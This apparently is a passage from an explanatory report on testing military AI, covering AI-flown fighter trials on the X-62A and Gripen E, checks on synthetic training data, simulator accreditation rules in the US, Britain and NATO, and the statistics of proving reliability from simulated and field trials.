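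The monitor compares measurements with fixed numbers, regardless of why the agent chose a manoeuvre. This makes it far easier to check than a neural network, and engineers can check it once and then replace the agent as often as they like. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this design with letting its team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues.

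The limits have to leave room for recovery. A jet diving at 250 metres per second might lose 150 metres of height each second. If the pilot needs two seconds to react, the jet drops 300 metres. It then loses about another 320 metres while curving back to level flight with an acceleration of 4 g. Recovery therefore takes about 620 metres, so a minimum height of 500 metres would be too low, even though nothing has gone wrong yet when the jet reaches it.

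An agent trained without these limits may trip them constantly, and each trip ends the manoeuvre that the engineers wanted to study. That gives them good reason to put the same limits into the simulator. The trips also don't show whether an agent's tactics are sound, because an agent can stay inside all 200 limits and still fly into the range of an enemy missile.

The Gripen E is designed to keep its flight-control software separate from its mission software, so Saab can update the mission software without touching the flight-control software. Felstead (2025) reports in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* that the aircraft could therefore carry Centaur outside military test ranges. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

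### Centaur on the Gripen E

Centaur fights *beyond visual range*, meaning the aircraft find each other by radar and exchange missiles from many kilometres away. These fights depend less on precise aerodynamics than gunfights do, and much more on what the sensors detect and how far the missiles reach. A simulator for them therefore needs good sensor and missile models above all.

According to Felstead, Centaur receives the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. It can navigate, manoeuvre, engage targets and coordinate with other aircraft. Serious integration work began in April 2025, and the first flight followed eight weeks later. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project.

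Saab made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, but accounts of the first two differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says they took place via a simulator. Saab's announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), counts all three as flights with Centaur in the Gripen E. Most likely the real aircraft flew each time, at first against a simulated opponent, as the X-62A had.

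A crewed Gripen D was the opponent on the third flight. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Saab varied the starting distance, the speed and the angle between the aircraft. An early-warning aircraft gave both sides additional target data. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated missiles.

In some runs, Saab switched off the data from the command network. This was probably the most useful condition it tested in flight, because an agent trained with a complete picture of the sky might depend heavily on that picture, and a real enemy would try to jam the link. Saab gave no figures for how Centaur's behaviour changed.

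Helsing (2025) says in its own release that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" and that its readiness for the real world is "proven by its integration" on the Gripen. Integration proves that the software runs on the aircraft, receives its signals and can steer it, which is a real achievement after eight weeks. It doesn't show how closely the agent's choices in the air matched its choices in the simulator, or how often it won. Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt, who flew with Centaur, told reporters that it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with such support. His opinion is useful, but he works for the aircraft's manufacturer.

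The table sets the two sets of flights side by side.

| | X-62A, December 2022 to September 2023 | Gripen E with Centaur, May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real flights | 21 | 3 |
| Engagements with a crewed opponent | Some in September 2023, number not given | Several on the third flight, number not given |
| Simulated experience | 5 fights in the 2020 final, besides training | About 50 pilot-years of training |
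| Conditions varied | Starting positions, defence and attack, simulated and real opponents | Distance, speed, angle, command data on or off |
| Source of target data | No real-world sensors integrated | Own sensors and an early-warning aircraft |
| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated |
| Figures published | Flights, lines of software changed, closest approach | Flights, time needed for integration |
| Announced without figures | Good performance by the agents | Successful manoeuvres, human-level ability |

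The Swedish trial used more realistic inputs, while the American trial included far more flights. Neither tested a single, unchanged version of an agent in enough engagements to support a claim about its reliability.

Helsing's figures for simulated experience also vary. Its head of AI estimated that in a few hours the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years, or 12,500 hours at 250 flying hours a year. ZME Science, citing the *Financial Times*, gives another Helsing figure of one million flight hours in 72 hours. The two figures may describe different training runs, and both measure how much computing the company used.

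### From single aircraft to fleets

By September 2026, AI-enabled systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA has moved on to longer-range fights and more aircraft.

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force's VENOM programme has fitted standard F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had controlled one of these aircraft in flight. A pilot stays in the cockpit and uses a switch to change between human and AI control, and the kit does not change the aircraft's core software. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the flights came two years after the modifications began.

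Two F-16s differ slightly in weight, engine wear and sensor accuracy, just as two T-72s differ in their side skirts. Developers with several aircraft can therefore adjust an agent on one and test it on another. If it flies equally well on both, they have some evidence that it did not merely adapt to the first.

DARPA will use the fleet in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which is meant to handle several aircraft at once and incomplete information about the enemy. DARPA's announcement is more cautious than Helsing's. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare and how far people could trust it there. The July flights tested the aircraft and the switch, so DARPA still has to answer those questions through AIR.

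On 30 October 2026 Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the company had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E and that they were ready for operational use. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026) dates the start of these flights to about two years earlier, while *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates it to 2025. The agents' tasks include assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage after an attack. Nilsson said the remaining delay depended on how quickly FMV and the air force could absorb the agents, which could take months or several years. Work on Centaur also continues.

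"Ready", like "human-level", is an announcement from which people outside Saab and its customer cannot tell how many flights the agents made, in what weather or against whom. The customer, FMV, may know much more, and would be unwise to accept the agents without that evidence.

Saab trains flying agents in what it calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy. Engineers start from a defined operational need, train an agent in simulation, test it under difficult and degraded conditions, and collect evidence before it flies. Computing power used to limit the training. Saab's old machines could simulate a one-hour flight 1,200 times in an hour. The company says it can now do so a billion times in an hour, using 1,152 new graphics processors in Linköping.

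If the simulator updates the aircraft 50 times per second, each processor has to calculate about 43 million updates per second. This is conceivable with a simple flight model, but would be much harder with a detailed radar, jamming and several missiles in the air, which matter most beyond visual range. Saab may therefore have to choose, for each training run, between a very large number of simple fights and fewer realistic ones.

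The extra speed lets a developer search through rare situations, such as a sensor failing just as a missile appears, by trying thousands of variants overnight. An hour of real flying still yields only one hour of measured data.

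## How synthetic data and simulators are checked before use

Before relying on synthetic data, engineers can compare the data with measured data or check the simulator that produced them. Comparing data takes hours or days and mainly helps a laboratory improve its training images. Checking a simulator can take years, but armed forces need it when they want simulated results to count as evidence that a component is fit for service.

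### Measuring the distance between datasets

The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) is a common measure of how much two sets of images differ. It uses Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs. A program runs every image through the network and saves 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network calculates just before its answer. For each set of images, the program then works out the average of every feature (the list μ) and how much the features vary, separately and together (the covariance matrix Σ). The distance between a measured set m and a synthetic set s is

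FID = |μₘ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₛ − 2(ΣₘΣₛ)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. If the features vary independently, each one contributes

(difference in average)² + (difference in spread)²

and the FID is the sum of these contributions. Spread here means the standard deviation.

Suppose one feature measures the brightness of a vehicle's engine deck. In the measured images, half the vehicles have warm engines with a brightness of 8 and half have cold engines with a brightness of 2, so the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. In the simulated images, every engine is running, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1. This feature adds (5 − 8)² + (3 − 1)² = 13 to the Fréchet inception distance (FID). That number means little without a baseline, so a careful laboratory also calculates the FID between two random halves of its measured images, which shows how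 large it gets when there is no real difference.

If the engineer now draws the brightness of each simulated engine from a bell curve with an average of 5 and a spread of 3, the distance falls to zero, although about two thirds of the simulated engines are more than one unit away from both real values. This error may do little harm, since random temperatures were good enough for finding ships in the IRShips experiments. Wrong labels are worse, but swapping the labels of the T-62s and the T-72s does not change the FID, because it is calculated without them. Copies of the measured images would also score zero, although they would teach a detector nothing new.

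A large distance can also be misleading, because synthetic images that differ greatly from the measured ones can still be useful for training. Domain randomisation increases this difference on purpose. Giving the simulated ZSU-23-4 an unrealistically cold engine probably made it less like the real vehicle too, but it improved the detector.

The FID has two further problems with military sensor data. Inception was trained on ordinary photographs, so its features may not capture differences that matter in a sonar image. A laboratory can use the features of its own detector instead, but then its distances can't be compared with those of another laboratory. The FID also needs many images. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, while 28 sonar images of a target provide only 57,344 feature values to estimate them. With so few images, the distance comes out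 too large even if both sets come from the same source.

### Training a network to tell real from synthetic

Engineers can also train a classifier to distinguish real images from synthetic ones, using some of the labelled images for training and the rest for testing. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, an accuracy near 50 per cent means the classifier found no usable difference between them. Blanford and Williams used this test on their sonar images of spheres.

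A classifier trained to distinguish real images from synthetic ones can detect differences in how details combine, even when the averages and spreads match, but it may also react to details that don't matter. If a laboratory compresses its measured images but not its rendered ones, the classifier can reach 100 per cent accuracy by detecting traces of compression rather than differences in how the tanks look. The laboratory should remove such differences first. Even then, the accuracy doesn't show which difference the classifier found or whether it would affect a target detector. TNO's vehicle detector grouped rendered and real images separately, but the rendered images still helped it.

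A classifier trained to tell synthetic images from real ones may score near 50 per cent only because it was too small or had too few examples. One way to test for this is to damage some synthetic images deliberately, for instance by deleting the shadow behind each target. If the classifier can't tell these from real images either, its failure on the undamaged ones is not evidence of their quality.

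### Testing on held-out measured data

The most direct way to check whether synthetic data helps is to train one component with it and one without, then test both on measured data that neither has seen. Most of the experiments with radar, infrared and camera images used some form of this test.

The test score can be too high if neighbouring video frames appear in both the training and test sets, or if the model is tuned on the test images. A poor training procedure can make it too low, as with the infrared ships.

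A laboratory often makes synthetic data because it has no measurements of a certain vehicle, so it also has none to test on. It can instead test its method on a vehicle it has measured. It sets the measurements aside, simulates the vehicle using only the kind of information it would have about a foreign one, trains on the simulated data and then tests on the real images. The French team did this with its downloaded 3D models. Success with a T-72 is some reason to trust the method with a newer tank, provided that the new 3D model is about as good.

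The checks that take less work are still useful, because a laboratory can run them on every new version of its images and save the measured test set for the few versions that look promising. When the results conflict, the result on measured data should usually take precedence, unless the test set is tiny.

### The Thales and Faculty study

Results from a tiny test set can be confusing, as a British study shows. In the study, announced in ADS Advance's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI* (March 2026), the defence company Thales and the AI company Faculty wanted a repeatable way to decide whether synthetic data were good enough for a defence application. Their detector had to tell cylinders from clutter in acoustic images. They had only 28 real images with a target, against about 1,250 each of real clutter, synthetic targets and synthetic clutter. The synthetic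 images were Blender renderings that a GAN had altered to resemble real recordings.

The researchers first compared simple image statistics. One was the *spectral centroid*, the average frequency of the patterns in an image:

centroid = Σ f · A(f) ÷ Σ A(f)

Here A(f) is the strength of the pattern that repeats f times across the image. Broad shapes have low frequencies and speckle has high ones. An image with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 at frequencies 1, 5 and 20 has a centroid of 4.1. Removing the finest pattern lowers the centroid to 2.3.

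The synthetic images had much lower centroids than the real ones, for both targets and clutter. They were also more uniform, as measured by a statistic that compares pixels a fixed distance apart. GANs often learn the coarse patterns of a style before its fine detail, so this is a plausible weakness of the method. The researchers treated the differences as things to fix, for example by adding fine noise.

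They then trained a small network on six mixtures of images and tested it separately on real and synthetic images. In two mixtures they used 11 real targets and gave them extra weight. With 1,251 images of real clutter in the training set, each real target counted 114 times, so that targets and clutter had about equal total weight. In three other mixtures they expanded the real targets to 1,251 by rotating and mirroring them and adding noise.

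The table gives the average precision and the F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision because missing a target was a more serious error than a false alarm.

| Training images | Average precision, real | Average precision, synthetic | F2, real | F2, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic + 11 real targets + 1,251 real clutter | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
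| Synthetic + 11 real targets + 12 real clutter | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic + expanded real targets + real clutter | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Same, with half the synthetic images | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Real only, with expanded targets | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Thales and Faculty judged the synthetic data by the gap between the network's scores on real and synthetic images, which should be close to zero. For average precision, the gap was between 0.19 and 0.38 whenever the training set contained synthetic images, and 0.03 when it did not. They concluded that the network processed the two kinds of image differently.

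The network in the last row has a small gap but also the lowest average precision on real images, so it may have been guessing. Subtracting the training images from the totals leaves about 17 images of each kind for validation and testing together, which suggests that the test sets had as many targets as pieces of clutter. Guessing would then give an average precision of about 0.5, and calling every image a target would give an F2 of 0.83. Several scores in the table are close to these values. A detector that is equally bad on real and synthetic images also has a small gap, so the gap is informative only alongside a good score on real images.

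The average precision on real images suggests the opposite of the study's verdict. Every network trained with synthetic images scored higher than the one trained without them, and the network trained only on synthetic images scored highest. But the test included at most 17 real targets, so a few images could change that order, and the study doesn't establish whether the synthetic data helped.

The F2 of 0.17 in the first row probably comes from an alarm threshold set too high rather than from poor training images. That network's validation images were all synthetic, so the researchers presumably had to set the threshold without measured ones. A network can rank real targets above clutter fairly well and still miss most of them if the threshold is too high. Using a few measured images to set the threshold might have helped more than better rendering.

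### Learning the source instead of the target

The researchers also examined the network trained on synthetic images, expanded real targets and real clutter. They mapped its internal representations of the images with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. The training images formed four groups: real targets, real clutter, synthetic targets and synthetic clutter. The network had learned to separate real from synthetic images, though this was not its task. On new images, it still separated synthetic targets from synthetic clutter, but it mixed up real targets and real clutter.

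Thales and Faculty say the problem is that the synthetic images are too easy to classify. If every synthetic target has a slightly smoother outline than the synthetic clutter, a network can sort thousands of training images by that one feature. That rule fails on real images, so the network handles those separately, and can do so by memorising a handful of real targets and their altered copies. Its training error is then low even though it has learned little about real targets.

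This account is plausible, but the network trained only on real images also failed on new real targets. Eleven originals, even with rotated and mirrored copies, may be too few for a network with 11.7 million adjustable parameters. Repeating the experiment with 200 real targets would help separate the two explanations. If the network still mixed up real targets and clutter, the synthetic images would be the likelier cause.

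The shortcut is more dangerous when an image's source predicts its label, as it could have in TNO's experiment with dummy munitions. Thales and Faculty reduced that risk by including synthetic clutter.

Both companies could gain commercially if ministries paid for the kind of assurance that the study recommends. Thales says in *The harness, not the model* that its defence AI business has more than 800 AI and data specialists. The poor scores the companies published do little to promote the data, which makes the measurements easier to believe, but their recommendations deserve more scepticism. *Synthetic data is not a shortcut* (Collins, Clay and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary, argues that nobody can claim assurance for a model trained or validated on synthetic data without first assuring the data. This is right when the test data are synthetic, but it goes too far for training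 data. If a detector finds 95 of 100 targets in a varied and independent set of measured images, it has shown that it can do so, however strange its training images were.

### Accrediting a simulator step by step

Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* suggests asking whether data are good enough for a particular use, set of conditions and kind of model. Simulation engineers have long organised verification, validation and accreditation around much the same question. Suppose an army wants to test a vehicle detector on simulated infrared images because it can't wait for every kind of weather. It could proceed as follows.

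1. The army states the intended use, such as longwave images of parked vehicles 1 to 3 kilometres away, by day and by night, without snow.
2. It sets acceptance criteria before anyone sees results. For example, the simulated contrast between hull and ground must be within 2 °C of the measured contrast in at least 90 per cent of comparisons, both by day and by night.
3. The programmers verify the software. A simulated plate with no sunlight or engine heat, in surroundings at air temperature, must settle at air temperature.
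4. A team measures real vehicles that played no part in building the simulator, then simulates the same vehicles in the same weather.
5. The accrediting authority compares the results with the criteria and writes down what the simulator may and may not be used for.

Suppose the simulator meets the tolerance in 47 of 50 daytime comparisons and 36 of 50 night-time comparisons. The authority should accredit it for daytime tests only. If the army had set the criterion only after seeing these results, someone might have proposed 80 per cent over all 100 comparisons, and the simulator would have passed for night-time tests as well.

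The comparison in step 4 is usually the expensive part, and MSG-181's field trial with metal test objects is an example. Temperature contrast may also be the wrong thing to compare for a learned detector, which may rely on something else. The army could run the detector on matched pairs of measured and simulated images and count how often it gives the same answer for both. If it finds the vehicle in 45 of 50 measured images and 45 of 50 simulated ones, but the misses fall in different pairs, the totals agree even though the simulator is a poor guide to which vehicles the detector will miss.

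### A common method for the argument

Two teams could follow these steps and still leave records that others can't compare. NATO and the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), an international body of simulation developers and users, therefore developed the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV). The NATO task group MSG-073 worked on it, and SISO published it in three volumes in 2012 and 2013. *GM-VV Part 3* (Voogd, 2014) presents it as a recommended practice for building an argument about whether a simulation is acceptable.

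The argument is laid out as a tree. The goal is at the top, for example that the army can use the infrared simulator for daytime tests. The criteria it depends on are below, such as correct vehicle temperatures, atmospheric losses and camera blur. Each criterion leads to a test, and each test to a piece of evidence. The team then works back up from the evidence to a recommendation on acceptance. If nobody has measured the real camera's blur, that branch ends without evidence, and an outsider can see the gap without knowing thermal physics.

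GM-VV provides a structure for the argument but doesn't set numerical thresholds, so an army still has to decide whether 2 °C is close enough. A team can also produce a well-organized argument tree that rests on weak evidence.

### What MSG-191's certification tests

NATO also certifies that simulations conform to shared interface standards, which is a much narrower check than testing their realism. Large exercises connect simulators from several countries, such as one for tanks and another for aircraft, which must exchange data while they run. NATO relies on the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard for such connections. The task group MSG-191, whose report appeared in 2025, worked on this certification.

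*NATO HLA Verification & Certification*, from the NATO Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence, describes a service that aims to verify that individual simulation components comply with NATO's interoperability standards. Developers can download the test tool and try it on a prototype. For certification, an accredited laboratory runs a set of test cases, and a simulator that passes earns "capability badges".

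If a tank simulator reports height in feet and an aircraft simulator reads it as metres, a tank on a hill 300 metres high will appear at 984 metres, floating in the air. A conformance test can catch that kind of mistake, but it would not flag a tank driving up a cliff at 200 kilometres per hour, as long as the simulator reports the position in the right format.

Certified simulators can also be inconsistent with each other when they are combined. If a tank simulator models fog and an aircraft simulator doesn't, the pilot can see the tank but the tank's crew can't see the aircraft. An agent trained to fly the aircraft in this combined simulation could learn to attack in fog, where it has an advantage it wouldn't have in reality.

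### What the US rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets binding rules for simulations that replace live data in operational tests, which check whether a system works when its users operate it. The manual covers physics-based models, hardware-in-the-loop tests, models of enemy equipment and digital twins, among others. The operational test agency, not the developer, accredits the simulation, and must normally do so before the runs that count as evidence.

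The plans must set the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty is tolerable. They must list the quantities to compare with live data, the conditions to vary, and any omitted conditions that could affect the result. Testers then have to estimate both the random error and any constant error in the model. More runs reduce only the random error.

The manual also forbids validating a simulation with data used "to create, fit, or train it". Under this rule, the engineers of the Have Remy project could not validate their F-16 simulator with the data they had used to adjust it to the X-62A. They would need other measurements, such as those from the later test flights.

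The rules are less strict where live data are missing. Testers can validate parts of a model separately, compare it with a more detailed one, consult experts or extrapolate from physical laws. They must discuss the limits of the results, and the lack of live data "may" prevent accreditation for those conditions, which leaves the decision to the test agency. This discretion is probably unavoidable, since a strict requirement for live data would prevent testers from simulating any enemy weapon that nobody has measured.

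When several programmes run their accredited models together, they must also confirm that differences in the models' assumptions do not make the combined output wrong. This check addresses the fog problem.

A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers systems with AI. Any simulation that supplements live data in their operational tests must follow the rules above. Test plans must also state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic. The manual distinguishes four datasets:

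| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the component | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished component | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational use | No |

No item in the independent set may appear in any other set, and the independent set must represent operational conditions, including some that differ from the training data. These rules prevent much of the tuning to test images that weakened several of the laboratory results. But the independent set may contain "real data, synthetic data, or both", and the manual sets no minimum share of real data. If one simulator made both the training images and the independent test images, both could still share its wrong assumptions, and the main safeguard would be the requirement to validate the simulator.

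The AI manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the Pentagon considered the test procedures for them immature. It therefore does not cover agents like those on the X-62A. A simulator that provides evidence for their operational tests would still need accreditation, but the rules on independent datasets don't apply to the agents. A list of test images would suit such an agent poorly, because its own actions determine what it encounters next.

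US law requires a major weapon programme to complete an operational test before full-rate production, and an assessment based exclusively on modelling or simulation does not count as that test. The law doesn't specify how much live testing is enough.

### How firmly the rules hold in 2026

Both manuals appear to remain in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no instruction on operational testing later than the one the manuals belong to. But programmes may now be able to avoid some of the requirements. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive the limit on tests by simulation alone, which is statutory, but the manuals' detailed procedures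 seem much easier to waive.

People outside the Pentagon will also find it harder to see what testers do. In August 2026, members of Congress protested that the operational test office, which issued both manuals, had taken all its public reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are broader than the simulation rules, so the finding doesn't show that programmes use unaccredited simulators, but it is a reason not to assume that a particular test followed the written requirements.

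### Britain and NATO

Britain divides the subject between two policies. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the main framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not currently available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams that accompanies a research tool on military AI ethics.

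The Ministry of Defence's simulation policy, *JSP 939 Part 1* (2023), requires simulation programmes to use authoritative data, meaning data from officially recognised sources. Only the ministry's simulation office and the technical authorities in the service commands can decide whether a programme complies. Authoritative data prevent two British simulators from giving the same tank different armour. Simulations still need to be compared with measurements, because an official figure for a tank's engine power doesn't show how hot its exhaust looks from two kilometres away.

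NATO has no common rule on what simulated evidence a member needs before it accepts a learned component. The alliance can recommend GM-VV and certify interfaces, but each nation decides what to accept. If one member approves a detector based on simulated tests, another member therefore does not automatically accept it. The second member would have to ask for the intended use, the criteria and the reference measurements, and the owner may refuse to share measurements of infrared or radar signatures.

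## What simulated tests can prove about behaviour in the field

Even with an accredited simulator, a buyer has to infer how often a component will fail in the field from how often it failed in simulation. Suppose an army will accept a driverless supply truck if it fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a person who steps into the road.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the truck fails in a share p of encounters and the trials are independent, so the result of one gives no hint about the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean series would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

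(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials with one failure.

The trials must also match the conditions met in service, in roughly the same proportions. Three thousand runs on one road in a dry week provide little evidence of performance on ice. Engineers must restart the count of trials whenever they retrain the component, unless they can show that the change makes no difference. Even if all 21 of the X-62A's early flights had used a single version of the software without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate per flight would have been 13 per cent.

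### Why a million simulated trials are not enough

Now suppose the army simulates a million encounters and the truck stops every time. The upper limit on the simulated failure rate is 3 in a million. In any encounter where the truck fails on the road, the simulated truck either fails too or stops. It follows that

field failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate

where the disagreement rate is the share of encounters in which simulation and field give different results. More simulated trials lower only the first term. To estimate the second, the army needs paired trials, in which it stages an encounter on a track and reproduces the same encounter in the simulator.

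If 100 paired trials show no disagreement, the disagreement rate could still be about 3 per cent, so the limit on the field failure rate is 3.0003 per cent. The 100 field trials alone would have given a slightly lower limit of 3 per cent. The combined limit is higher because both of its parts have to hold at once. If the army splits the 5 per cent risk of error equally between the two parts, the limit rises to about 3.7 per cent.

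### When one field trial counts for five

Simulation is more useful for estimating an average, such as how far from the person the truck stops. Suppose the truck stops an average of 6 metres away in 50 track trials. Simulations of the same 50 trials average 5.5 metres, but 10,000 simulated encounters of all kinds average 5 metres. The 50 trials were apparently easier than usual, so the analyst should lower the estimate from 6 metres to about 5.5.

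Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The estimate is

average field result − β × (simulated average for the same trials − simulated average for all encounters)

where β sets how much of the correction to apply. If F is the field result of a trial and G the simulated one, the variance of a corrected trial, which measures its random scatter, is

Var(F − βG) = Var(F) − 2β · Cov(F, G) + β² · Var(G)

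This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) ÷ Var(G), which leaves

(1 − ρ²) · Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between field and simulated results, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. At a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of the original, so one field trial is worth 1 ÷ 0.19, or about five, trials without the simulator. A constant bias in the simulator, such as a simulated truck that always stops exactly a metre too early, cancels in the subtraction.

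The calculation assumes an unlimited number of extra simulations. The table also shows the value of a paired trial with only ten extra simulations per trial.

| Correlation | Unlimited simulations | Ten per paired trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 field trials | 1.1 field trials |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.2 |

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to driverless cars, using 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The distance to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between the real drives and their copies. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives.

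The correlation was probably so high because the simulator reconstructed recorded scenes. An army testing a system for a future ambush would have no recording to reconstruct. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and simulation brought almost no benefit. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 paired trials to train a correction to the simulated results. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 6 per cent, because those 50 trials could no longer be used in the estimate.

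### Robot trials with imperfect simulators

*Prediction-powered inference* is a closely related method in which an analyst predicts the results of many cases, then corrects the average using a few cases whose true results are known. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a predictor that explains half of the variation roughly halves the number of true results needed, which matches the formula above. The paper's formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 true results.

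According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions make the result less precise but not invalid, provided the predictor was built without the data used for the correction. Otherwise the *confidence interval*, the range that should contain the true value, is too narrow. Engineers therefore can't use the same paired trials both to tune a simulator and to correct it.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp.

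With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval for one controller's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used over 25 per cent fewer hardware trials than the team would have needed to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone.

The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, for which the control-variate formula predicts a saving of nearly half. The actual saving was probably smaller because the team's intervals are guaranteed to hold even for small samples, and because its method subtracts the full simulated result instead of choosing the best β. Badithela and colleagues point out that control variates, as used for the driverless cars, lack this guarantee. When they used one simulator in place of reality, adding simulated trials could make the control-variate intervals miss the true value more often.

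With a second controller and four starting positions for the object, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20 per cent of the hardware trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which objects the robot would drop at the other three. An army that measures a high correlation on a mixture of easy and hard roads can't assume the correlation will be as high on the hard roads alone.

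When paired trials are not possible, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a neural network that predicts real results from simulations, older versions of the system and data from other places. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 per cent. The method still needs real results from the conditions in which the system will operate, and these may not exist for a war.

### Why rare failures are different

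A truck that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 paired trials without a failure. The field results are then all the same, which leaves no variation from which to calculate β. An analyst who applied the formula anyway would get a variance of zero and conclude that the truck never fails, when the correct upper limit on its failure rate is still 3 per cent.

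The true correlation may be high. If the real and simulated trucks each fail once in 1,000 encounters, and nine out of ten failures coincide, the correlation is 0.9. But to find this out, the army would need about 10,000 paired trials to see just ten field failures. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines predictions with a limited number of checked cases, reports a similar problem on a dataset with rare events, where its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have.

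*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method whose guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. To test a claim, such as "the robot succeeds half the time", an analyst starts with an imaginary 1 euro and bets against the claim before each real trial. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5 per cent, so an analyst who reaches that amount can reject the claim.

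The simulator affects only the size of the bets. A cautious analyst might bet 50 per cent of the money on each trial, gaining that amount after a success and losing it after a failure, and would need eight successes in a row to pass 20 euros. If the simulator predicts that the robot will nearly always succeed, the analyst can bet 90 per cent each time and need only five. If the simulator is wrong, the first failure loses most of the money and the analyst needs more trials, but a true claim is no more likely to be rejected. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods, or 32 per cent narrower with at most 30 real trials.

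The method is still subject to the rule of 3 ÷ n. To show that the truck's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the analyst must bet against a success rate of 99.9 per cent. The largest permitted bet gains only 0.1 per cent per success, so reaching 20 euros takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, even with a perfect simulator.

### Bounding the gap or avoiding it

Engineers can also try to bound the difference between simulator and reality directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a statistical limit on how far the simulator's predicted motion can be from the real motion, for every state and control input. Any such limit needs an assumption about how quickly the gap can change between measured points. That assumption is reasonable for a truck's brakes but harder to justify for a neural network processing an image of a person under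 a camouflage net, because a slight change in the image might change the network's output.

Another method, from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), uses recordings of a safe controller already in service to judge a new one trained in simulation. If the old controller brakes in 20 per cent of cases in some situation and the new one would brake in 60 per cent, the outcomes recorded after braking count three times as much. Before the new controller is put into service, the weighted recordings give an upper limit on the harm it would cause.

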